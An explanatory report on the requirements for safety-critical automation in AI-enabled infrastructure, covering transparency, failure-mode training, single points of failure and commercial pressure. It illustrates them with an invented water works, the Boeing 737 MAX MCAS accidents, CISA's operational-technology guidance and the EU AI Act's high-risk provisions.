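# Requirements for safety-critical automation in AI-enabled infrastructure: transparency, training for failures, single points of failure and commercial pressure

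## What is safety-critical automation, and what is being asked of it?

Safety-critical automation is any machine function that senses, decides or acts in place of a person in a setting where a mistake can injure people or cut off a service they depend on. Much of it runs *critical infrastructure*, meaning systems such as electricity, water, transport and communications whose loss would seriously harm public safety, health, security or the economy. Most of this automation is old and simple, such as a float switch that starts a pump when a tank runs low, or the signalling that keeps two trains out of the same stretch of track. In recent years companies have begun to add machine-learning components, which has made four existing demands from engineers, regulators and accident investigators more important. These demands concern what the people in charge can see, which failures they have practised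 handling, how many faults the service can survive, and how commercial pressure affects safety.

These computers are *operational technology* (OT), meaning devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Industrial controllers are the typical example, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's definition also includes fire control and door access systems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is based on that definition. It is voluntary guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies, including the FBI and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security.

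An *operator* is the person who supervises the automation and may have to take over from it, and the *owner* is the company that owns the plant. Companies that run grids often call themselves grid operators, but this report uses the word only for people, because only a person can watch a screen or practise for an emergency.

A *learned model* is a component whose behaviour comes from fitting to data, whereas a conventional program follows rules that an engineer wrote. "AI" is a broader and vaguer term. CISA and its partners also apply it to statistical modelling and even to ladder logic, the rule-based code that has run industrial controllers for decades. A utility described as using AI may therefore have no learned models.

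A *failure mode* is a specific way in which something can go wrong, such as a pump seizing or a valve sticking. Learned models have less familiar failure modes. One is drift, where a model becomes less accurate because the plant no longer resembles the data the model learned from. Another is fabrication, where a language model can give a plausible but false answer. In both cases, the output is wrong but still arrives on time and in the right format, so nothing looks broken.

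A *safe state* is a condition in which equipment can be left without danger after a component fails, as when a train stops at a red signal. An airliner in flight has no such state until it lands. A power grid can shut down without harm to its transformers, but hospitals then have to run on diesel, so for much infrastructure no state is both safe and in service. The *fallback*, the simpler automation or manual control that takes over when the main system is unfit for use, is therefore important.

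### Control, advice and protection

The harm a bad output can do depends on whether the automation's job is ordinary control, advice or protection. Ordinary control continuously adjusts equipment to keep it near its target. For example, a governor opens a generator's steam valve as demand rises. Control is *closed-loop* when the machine's output goes straight to the equipment and the resulting measurements come back to the machine, with no person in between. Advice leaves the action to the operator, as when software predicts that a power line might overload this afternoon and suggests a different switching arrangement. Protection is separate equipment that monitors a few measurements and trips (disconnects or shuts down) a line or pump when they pass a limit, whatever the control system or the operator is doing.

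Operators must act before automatic protection disconnects equipment. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, written with staff of European grid, rail and air traffic organisations, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues use the term "last time to decide" for the deadline minus the time a remedy needs to take effect. Suppose a power line is heating up and will trip at 14:30, and bringing another generator up takes 12 minutes. The operator must act by 14:18. Otherwise, the heat will keep expanding the line until it disconnects automatically, and its load will move to other lines.

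The three jobs also differ in which safeguards remain if a learned model makes a mistake. If the model gives bad advice, an operator may reject it, and the trip remains if the operator doesn't. If the model is in closed-loop control, the trip may be the only safeguard. If the model were inside the protection system itself, there would be no further safeguard, which is a good reason to keep protection simple and separate.

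### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers commonly map an industrial site with the Purdue model, which divides it into levels from the equipment at the bottom to the business offices at the top. CISA and its partners use the model to sort AI applications.

| Purdue level | What is there | AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valves and motors | A source of data for training predictive models or spotting unusual readings |
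| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers that regulate one process | Small pre-trained models in some newer controllers, for detecting anomalies, balancing load or holding a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory systems | Operators' screens and the software that oversees one process or line | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervisory systems | Site management software and "historians", the databases of past measurements | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
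| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate computing | Language models and AI agents for office workflow; joint analysis of plant and office data for performance and security threats |

Predictive models are typical of levels 0 to 3. Language models are typical of levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The least predictable kind of model is therefore usually furthest from the physical equipment, and the agencies want it kept out of safety decisions. Level 1 deserves the most attention because its listed uses, balancing load and holding a safe state, are control tasks. The uses listed for levels 2 and 3 produce an alert, a forecast or a recommendation that somebody has to act on. AI at the business levels can still affect the equipment, since the agencies also place autonomous cyber-defence there, and a tool that blocks network traffic on its own can interrupt the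 plant below it.

The table includes both established and potential uses, so it shows where AI could be used but gives little indication of how much is in use. Owners may not know how much they have either, because replacing a worn-out controller can introduce a learned model. According to CISA, some OT devices now come with AI built in, and some of those need an internet connection to work.

### How far adoption has gone

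No public census of these systems exists yet, but New York has begun one. On 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, ordered electric, gas and water companies to list every use they make of AI and to disclose their policies for it. The first reports are due within 60 days, by mid-November, and the companies must then report twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). At this stage the exercise is closer to a questionnaire than to an audit, as headlines called it. The order lists the regulators' worries, among them misconfiguration, fabricated output and "functional brittleness", but contains no findings about what the companies run. It defines an AI system as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set, so the replies may well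 include a good deal of conventional software.

Connecticut is at an earlier stage. In October its attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel petitioned the state's utility regulator for a similar review. Tong is sure that the utilities use AI, but the extent and scope of that use are not public, according to *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (WSHU, 2026). The petition relies on what two of the companies, Avangrid and Eversource, have said about adopting AI tools, according to *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (Keller, 2026).

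Most of the deployments that companies have made public are in inspection, forecasting and paperwork. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of trade reporting, describes several in New York. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and detecting early signs of equipment trouble. The New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone data on vegetation near its lines. National Grid has deployed GridCARE, a system that helps free up connection capacity for large new customers. PJM Interconnection, which runs the high-voltage grid across a large part of the eastern United States, has a tool from Google's Tapestry project, HyperQ, that reviews applications to connect new power plants and checks, for instance, whether the applicant has shown control of the site. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that the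 Texas grid company ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for connection planning. An error in any of these can be expensive, but staff usually have days or weeks to find it.

On real-time operation, PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), writes in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that "we're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid", and lists forecasting, outage planning and operator training as tasks that AI tools can help with. In the control rooms that Mussi and colleagues describe, even advisory tools are scarce. Power grid engineers have good simulators but few tools that propose a remedy, so they think of candidate actions themselves and test them one at a time. Air traffic supervisors decide when to split or merge sectors of airspace without any integrated system to support them. Railways are exploring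 two designs. In one, software reschedules trains by itself while people supervise, and in the other, dispatcher and software work out the new timetable together.

Several projects aim to fill that gap, but they are still at the research stage. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory will test decision aids from Amazon Web Services on storm, wildfire and attack scenarios in its operations centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. The US Department of Energy announced 278 AI research projects in July 2026, several of them on grid operation. One of the scientists involved, Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory, complained that operators examine a handful of possible futures when there can be billions of plausible ones, according to POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. The industry is also still working out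 how to tell when such a tool is ready. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, has set up a group of more than 25 organisations, including PJM, to write a common framework of failure modes, levels of autonomy and guardrails, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*.

The clearest examples of closed-loop control are on the customer's side of the meter. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* covers two applications that have started to come online: software that automatically adjusts the heating and cooling of large buildings, and software that moves consumption to cheaper hours. RAND's researchers modelled one very cold week in Europe and found that the building controller more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 percent. A mistake in one building would leave an office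 cold, but the same mistake in every building that runs the software would cause a sudden swing in demand. RAND also reports that grid companies have begun to use AI to monitor lines and isolate faults. Fault isolation is closed-loop control if the software opens the switch itself, and advice if a person decides whether to open it.

On this evidence, learned models are common around the control room, rare as advisers inside it, and hard to find in direct control of a public network. The last finding is the least certain, because companies publicise the projects they are proud of and would not announce a small model inside a level 1 controller. Even the companies may have few records. An expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities cannot trace afterwards which inputs an AI system used, what it did with them and why. Nearly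 all of the named cases also come from electricity. New York's order covers water companies, but there is little public detail about them.

### The four demands at an invented water works

A hypothetical water works takes water from a river, filters it, adds chlorine and pumps it up to a tank above a town of 40,000 people. Every ten minutes, a machine-learning model takes readings from five sensors: the cloudiness of the river, the water temperature, the flow, the level in the tank, and the chlorine remaining in the water as it leaves the plant. It uses these readings to recommend a pump speed and a chlorine dose. The operator, alone on the night shift, accepts these settings or types in others, and a local controller keeps the equipment at the chosen settings.

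The model's output is advisory, and the controller handles ordinary control. Protection is separate from both. One trip stops the dosing pump if chlorine exceeds a fixed limit, and another stops the main pumps if their intake runs dry. The fallback, which the operator can select with a switch, is to dose in fixed proportion to flow. Stopping everything is safe for the machinery, but the tank holds only nine hours of water. Once it empties, pressure in the mains drops and dirty groundwater can seep in through leaks.

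Now the chlorine sensor slowly fouls and begins to read too high. Each night the model recommends a little less chlorine, until bacteria can survive in the water that reaches the taps. The trip does not act, because the designers built it only to catch too much chlorine.

The first demand is that operators can see what the automation is doing, what it relies on and what it will do next. At this plant the screen shows a recommended dose and an "accept" button. It doesn't show that the whole reduction depends on one sensor, or that the plant is using less chlorine per litre than at any time that year. An operator who knew either fact might have taken a sample by hand.

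The second demand is that operators should practise recognising and handling the specific ways in which the automation can fail. Suppose the operator does become suspicious of the model. The operator has never run the plant on the fallback and isn't sure what ratio suits a muddy river in spring, so after a nervous half-hour the model is back in use. *Failure-mode training* here means training people. Adding examples of fouled sensors to the model's training data may also be useful, but it wouldn't prepare the operator to handle a failure.

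There is also an alarm for low chlorine, but it stays silent because it uses the same sensor as the model and the screen, so all three get the same wrong reading. The third demand is that no single fault should bring down the service. Buying two of everything is not enough to meet this demand, because a second sensor of the same make in the same pipe would probably foul at the same rate. The fault can also be outside the sensors. If the model runs on a supplier's servers and sixty other water works use it, one bad update reaches all of them on the same night.

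The fourth demand is that safety should come before commercial pressure. The owner bought the model to save on chemicals and staff. To deliver the savings on schedule, the manager cut hand sampling from every shift to twice a week and put off buying a second sensor of a different kind until the next budget. Neither decision looked reckless, because each saved a known sum that year and the harm it risked might never come. Together they removed the two checks that would have caught the fault. Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months, also had an automatic function that acted on the reading of a single sensor.

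## What does the Boeing 737 MAX show about all four demands?

The Boeing 737 MAX is an airliner that entered service in May 2017. One crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 (Lion Air flight 610) and another near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 (Ethiopian Airlines flight 302), killing all 346 people on board the two aeroplanes. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down repeatedly.

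The fullest account of Boeing's decisions is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which severely criticises both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that certifies US aircraft. It quotes Boeing's emails and meeting notes at length, so readers can often check its judgements against the evidence.

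### Why Boeing added MCAS, and how it worked

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aeroplane. It decided instead to put larger engines on its existing model, the 737 Next Generation. The 737 dates from 1967 and sits low, and the existing engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher.

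The new position changed how the aeroplane flew at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. At high angles the MAX tended to pitch up further. In a tight, fast turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots also felt the control column slacken, although the rules call for smooth resistance. Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, found them unsatisfactory, and turned to software called MCAS. In 2020 American, Canadian and European regulators evaluated flights with MCAS switched off and suggested that the MAX might have met the standards without it.

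*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a set of recommendations from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the short rule that MCAS followed in the version Boeing first delivered. MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted. If the angle of attack reading from one sensor passed a limit, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. When the reading dropped below the limit, it moved the stabiliser back. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

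MCAS uses closed-loop control, which works only if the sensor reading falls when the nose falls. If the sensor is stuck at a high value, the reading stays high after MCAS lowers the nose, so MCAS lowers the nose again.

Boeing made MCAS more powerful late in development. The original version acted only at high speed and in manoeuvres that airline passengers almost never experience, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could now act in the minutes after take-off, when the aeroplane is near the ground and the crew is busy.

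### The two accidents

The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to the left side of the aircraft. It read about 20 degrees higher than the one on the right. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down several times until a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised what was happening. He told the crew to use two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, and they adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. The captain reported several warnings to the maintenance staff but did not mention the stabiliser or the switches.

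The next morning's crew therefore took over a faulty aeroplane without the fact that would have helped them most. As flight 610 lifted off, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started. His airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser for ten seconds. They reversed the movement, and MCAS acted again. They then extended the flaps, which stops MCAS from operating, and retracted them almost two minutes later. Over the next six minutes MCAS acted more than 20 times. The crew countered every movement, but the last few only partly, and the aeroplane dived into the sea.

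On Ethiopian flight 302, the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after lift-off, 59.2 degrees above the right one. The captain's stick shaker started, and MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds once the flaps were in. The captain partly reversed this movement and fully reversed the next, but the aeroplane was still out of balance. The crew discussed and used the cutout switches, but still had to pull hard on the control column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder shows two brief electric adjustments, which suggests that someone had turned the switches back on. MCAS moved the stabiliser for the last time five seconds later.

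### What the pilots could see

Lion Air's pilots had almost no transparency about what the automated system MCAS was doing, because the flight manual did not mention it. On 30 March 2016, at about eight in the morning, MAX programme managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. At 11:16, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the manual and training material. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether Forkner knew.

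Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, later defended leaving MCAS out of the manuals, saying they should contain only what pilots need to fly the aeroplane. There is a respectable case for short manuals, but company notes from 2013 show another reason. One employee warned that if Boeing presented MCAS as new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". The group agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the older speed trim system, which also adjusts the stabiliser. Boeing says it never hid MCAS from the FAA and repeatedly told regulators about it by name, including its extension to low speeds. The committee's staff accept that the FAA received information about MCAS, but complain that it arrived in fragments and with little emphasis.

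The MAX was also supposed to have an alert for disagreement between its two angle-of-attack sensors. The alert did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet, because the software had tied it to an optional display that most airlines hadn't bought. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and scheduled the fix for 2020. By the first crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert, and the manual it gave Lion Air described the alert as if it worked. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety. The alert alone would not have stopped MCAS, but it would have told the crew that one of the sensors was wrong.

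In 2012 Boeing considered an MCAS warning light but dropped it. The light would have come on when MCAS failed to activate, but in the accidents MCAS activated when it should not have. The human-factors expert Mica Endsley told the committee that pilots needed a display showing each time MCAS engaged and what it did to the stabiliser.

The second crash is evidence against relying on disclosure alone. After the first, Boeing sent airlines a message that named and described MCAS, and the FAA ordered a revised procedure for a false angle-of-attack reading. The procedure told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them in the cutout position. The Ethiopian crew used those switches, but the aeroplane still crashed.

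### Training, and the pilots Boeing assumed

Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to fly the MAX without simulator training. The FAA grades conversion training from level A, which can be a few pages of reading, to level E, which requires a full flight simulator or a real aircraft. Boeing sought level B, which is computer-based instruction of up to 16 hours. The FAA granted it provisionally in 2016 and estimated that pilots could finish the course in about two hours.

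Pilots who had never heard of MCAS could not practise handling it. Simulator training wouldn't necessarily have helped, since a session designed from the same manual could also have left out MCAS. The pilots did have an older procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", one that moves when it shouldn't, and Boeing's safety case depended on them recognising an MCAS malfunction as a case of it.

Boeing's engineers recorded a typical reaction time of about four seconds, which matches the FAA's guidance. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic" because the pilot could no longer contain the aeroplane's excessive speed. Boeing repeated this finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing shared it with the FAA, airlines or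 pilots, and no rule required it to. The test showed that a professional pilot could take more than twice the assumed time and that in some conditions this would be fatal, although a single response cannot show how common such delays are.

Reaction time also only partly explains the accidents. The Ethiopian captain first used his electric trim about 12 seconds after MCAS began to act, when the aeroplane was still flyable. Neither accident crew treated the first movement as a runaway stabiliser and went straight to that procedure.

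The NTSB offers a convincing explanation of why pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed. When Boeing tested pilots' responses in the simulator, it moved the stabiliser without simulating a failed sensor. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. The real failure also set off the stick shaker and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Each symptom could suggest a different procedure, and the crew that landed safely in Jakarta worked through three checklists. MCAS also paused whenever the pilots adjusted the stabiliser, whereas Boeing had expected them to recognise a continuous movement.

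Research cited by the NTSB has found that competing alerts can exceed a person's mental capacity and narrow their attention, so that they respond late or to the wrong problem. The three Lion Air and Ethiopian flights fit that finding, but they don't show how much the extra alarms mattered, because no crew faced the same MCAS fault without them. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers test their assumptions about pilots against every alert a failure can produce, and that the FAA develop better methods for this. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already called for better methods.

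### One sensor

Every MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. The original MCAS software used only one at a time and never compared the two readings, so the second sensor gave no protection if the first failed. On both accident flights, the second sensor was working correctly, but MCAS acted on the faulty reading from the other.

Boeing had already built a more cautious MCAS for the KC-46, a military refuelling tanker. According to the House committee, that version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power to push the nose down. Pilots could override it by pulling back on the column. The MAX version lacked all of these safeguards.

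Engineers on the programme asked about the weakness. In December 2015 one of them, an *authorised representative* (a Boeing employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf), asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016 another engineer asked what would happen with a faulty reading, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it did not do so in the accidents. The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, later told the committee's staff that when he approved the more powerful version, he did not know that it relied on one sensor or that it could act repeatedly.

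The assumption about pilots made this design look acceptable. Aircraft manufacturers grade each hazard as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the grade determines how strict the design requirements are. Boeing graded a false MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it should be rare and might reduce control or add to the crew's workload. Boeing based that grade on the assumption that pilots would promptly recognise and correct the problem. In effect, the pilot was the backup for the sensor, but the sensor failure that triggered MCAS also set off alarms that made the pilot less reliable. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause defeats several supposedly separate safeguards.

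Boeing's checks after the redesign were incomplete. The NTSB records that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator and did not change its grade. But Boeing later acknowledged to the FAA that it had not redone its analyses of single and multiple failures.

### Schedule and sales

Commercial pressure is easiest to trace in the decisions about training. In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first US customer for the MAX, that promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In 2014 Boeing announced that pilots would not need a simulator course, while the FAA was still questioning that plan. When simulator training came up again in 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot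 wrote that "Boeing will not allow that to happen", and he talked at least one airline out of simulator training it had asked about.

The same goal affected the aircraft's equipment. In 2013 an engineer proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator, which computes airspeed as a check on the measured value. Managers rejected it because of its cost and the chance that it would lead to simulator training. Boeing also persuaded the FAA that it would be impractical and too expensive to fit the MAX with a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots decide which warning to deal with first. That system might have reduced the confusion in both cockpits.

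Boeing's notes about MCAS also mention cost. The entry in its tracking system for the 2013 discussion begins, "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". The wider programme was also under schedule pressure, and managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. In 2012 the programme cut 2,000 hours from its avionics testing to save money.

There is less evidence that commercial pressure led to the choice of a single sensor. The executive summary of the House committee's report describes engineers' questions about the sensor and the poor answers they received, but cites no document showing that anyone chose one sensor to save money or time. Pressure may have made people less willing to reopen the design, but ordinary error and poor communication could also explain the reliance on one sensor. The committee's staff also write that it is difficult to know whether information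 on MCAS was missing because of deliberate deception or poor judgement.

The FAA was poorly placed to resist commercial pressure. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. In a company survey that year, 39 percent of the authorised representatives who replied said they perceived "undue pressure". After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that an uncorrected MCAS could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, saying it lacked the data to justify grounding the aircraft.

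### What changed before the MAX flew again

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash and lifted the order in November 2020. It required changes to the aircraft, the manual and the training.

| Required change | Earlier arrangement | Demand it serves |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree | One sensor could trigger it | No single point of failure |
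| MCAS acts once for each high-angle event | It could act every few seconds | No single point of failure, by limiting what one fault can do |
| Pilots can counter MCAS by pulling back on the column | They needed the trim or cutout switches | No single point of failure, by keeping a manual fallback |
| Boeing separates some of the stabiliser's wiring | The wires ran closer together | No single point of failure |
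| The sensor-disagreement alert works on every aircraft | It was dead on most of the fleet | Transparency |
| The manual covers MCAS and has revised emergency procedures | The manual left MCAS out | Transparency and failure-mode training |
| Every MAX pilot trains in a simulator | A computer course of about two hours | Failure-mode training |

The changes in the first three rows gave the MAX much of what the tanker already had. None of the required changes deals with commercial pressure, although the simulator requirement did remove one incentive, since Boeing no longer had a simulator-free pilot conversion to protect. The House committee's staff left the wider problem, the FAA's dependence on the companies it oversees, to new legislation.

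### Disputes over crews, maintenance and blame

Investigators agree that MCAS acted on false data in both crashes, but disagree about how much the pilots and maintenance staff contributed. A Lion Air mechanic offered photographs as proof of the sensor repair, but Indonesian investigators rejected them because they showed a different aeroplane. A whistleblower alleged that Ethiopian Airlines staff had opened the aircraft's maintenance records the day after the crash, when they should have been sealed. The committee's staff could not say whether anyone had altered the records.

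The pilots' experience is also disputed. Both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, but the Ethiopian first officer had only 207, and his captain had reportedly not used the airline's MAX simulator. Dan Carey, who led the American Airlines pilots' union, told Congress it was presumptuous to claim that US-trained pilots would have saved the aircraft.

Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, attributed the second crash to MCAS and said little about the crew's performance. The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, published objections. They agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause, but they wanted the report to examine how the crew had handled the aeroplane and worked together. The Ethiopian investigators suspected that the sensor failed because of an electrical defect dating from production, while the NTSB thought that an object, most likely a bird, had struck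 it.

Both arguments can be right. A better-managed flight might have survived, as the earlier Lion Air flight did, but an aeroplane that needs an unusually good response from its crew after one sensor fails is still badly designed. The NTSB had taken that view in 2019, when it wrote that designers should limit the consequences of human error.

The criminal case against Boeing ended without a trial. In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the FAA over MCAS, and agreed to defer the prosecution. A jury acquitted Forkner of separate fraud charges in 2022. In 2024 the department said Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge in Texas rejected the deal. The department then settled with Boeing again, and in November 2025 the judge dismissed the charge at the government's request, over the objections of victims'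 families. The charge was about misleading the officials who set training requirements, so no court has decided whether it was a crime to let one sensor control the stabiliser.

### How far the case carries over

MCAS was fixed-rule software that did what its designers had specified. Once investigators had the flight data and the rule, they could explain each movement of the stabiliser, and Boeing could then change the rule and test the new one. A learned model may have no single rule to find, and retraining it to correct one fault can change its behaviour elsewhere. The lessons about sensors and training apply to both kinds of software, but a learned model would probably be harder to diagnose and correct than MCAS was.

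Infrastructure also differs from aviation. Airliners carry flight recorders, and their pilots hold licences for particular aircraft types. A regulator can ground a whole fleet, whereas a city cannot shut down its water supply in the same way. But many faults in a water works develop over hours or days, which gives operators more time than the MAX crews had.

A single case also can't show which change mattered most. Boeing and the FAA changed the sensors, software, alert, manual and training together, so nobody can say how safe the aircraft would have been with only some of those changes. Showing how often similar commercial pressure does no harm would require comparing many companies. Even the tanker is a poor comparison, because its MCAS differed from the airliner's in its sensors, power, ability to repeat and the way pilots could override it.

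## Which rules written for AI impose these demands, and how binding are they?

The FAA could ground the MAX because binding rules cover every part of an airliner, including its software. Few rules written for AI are as binding on infrastructure. The most detailed advice for plants is voluntary, and the European Union's main duties for AI in critical infrastructure do not apply until 2 December 2027. In the United States, federal agencies have mostly offered advice, and a few states have begun to ask utilities which AI systems they run. Older engineering rules still apply when a plant adds a learned model, though they were not written with such models in mind. They include training standards for grid operators and the nuclear requirement that safety systems survive any single failure.

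### The joint guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025 CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partners set out four principles for owners who want to use AI in operational technology. Owners should understand AI and its risks, decide whether a particular plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. When deciding whether a plant needs AI, owners should check whether an established tool would do the job before taking on something new and complex.

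For transparency, the agencies want operators to ask for outputs with clear documentation of how the system reached them. Owners should log the system's inputs and outputs, and make suppliers disclose which AI features a device contains and where its model runs. Suppliers that find signs their AI can give improper advice should tell their customers.

The agencies are less confident about explanation tools, which try to show why a model produced a particular output. These tools are meant to help AI developers understand their models, and the agencies call it an open question whether the tools would be adequate for OT. The doubt is reasonable, because an operator may have only minutes to interpret an explanation that a developer could study for a week.

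Owners should also learn how often the system raises false alarms and how often it misses faults, and compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks 200 pumps every day, raises a false alarm on 1 percent of checks, and catches nine of the ten faults that develop in a year. It will raise about 730 false alarms a year and nine true ones, so roughly one alert in 80 will be real. The supplier could truthfully advertise a 1 percent false-alarm rate, but operators would soon stop taking the alerts seriously.

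The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings or their own senses, and to know what to do if an output is wrong. This is close to failure-mode training, and it would have helped at the invented water works. But the guidance doesn't list failures to rehearse or set a schedule for running the plant by hand.

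The most concrete engineering advice is that any process using AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should decide in advance how poor the AI's outputs must become before the process reverts. They should also update their existing safety and emergency procedures to cover AI failures and ways to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies also want owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

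A threshold helps only if it uses an independent measurement, and the low-chlorine alarm at the water works did not use one. The agencies mention alternative sensors as one way to involve a person, but they do not recommend a separate sensor for every safety-relevant measurement.

The agencies' firmest advice is that AI such as large language models (LLMs) "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because LLMs can fabricate information. This wording does not rule out an LLM that summarises alarms for an operator who then decides, although the agencies also warn that false information can lead a decision-maker into unsafe conditions. It also does not clearly rule out the small predictive models that some controllers already use to hold a known safe state.

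The guidance covers commercial pressure only briefly. The agencies advise owners to weigh cost alongside safety, security, performance and complexity, but do not rank these factors. In their worked example, a fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures and measures success by 25 percent less downtime, 15 percent lower maintenance costs and a 10 percent gain in equipment effectiveness. The only risk the company lists is replacing equipment too early. It omits the more dangerous error, in which the model reports a failing generator as healthy.

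The guidance is voluntary, but owners can make parts of it binding by writing them into supply contracts, as the agencies recommend for the disclosure of AI features. After an accident, a claimant might also cite the guidance when arguing what a careful owner would have done.

### When infrastructure AI counts as high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, and its most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Most of these duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. Others fall on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, which here is usually the owner. The Act's scope article covers providers that sell into the EU, wherever they are based (*AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

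An AI system in infrastructure is high-risk if its provider intends it as a *safety component* in managing and operating certain services. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counts six such services in Annex III of the Act: critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Railways and air traffic are not listed and fall mainly under their own sectors' laws.

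How much the Act covers therefore depends on the meaning of "safety component". Article 3 defines it as a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce such risks. The Omnibus also excludes systems that companies use solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or convenience. Under Article 6(1b), this exclusion does not apply to any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

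Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests a smaller group: systems that directly protect infrastructure or people's health and safety, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Its examples are systems for monitoring water pressure and for controlling fire alarms in cloud computing centres. Read literally, the recital would exclude an AI system that runs the pumps at a waterworks, because the waterworks could not function without it. That would be strange, since a system in direct control can do more harm than a monitor. Article 6(1b) supports the broader reading, and an article carries more legal weight than a recital.

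If the chlorine model at the invented water works fails, bacteria can survive in the water. It would therefore probably count as a safety component under Article 6(1b), even if its supplier called it an optimiser that saves chemicals. A model that only schedules pumping for hours when electricity is cheap would probably not count, unless a bad schedule could empty the tank.

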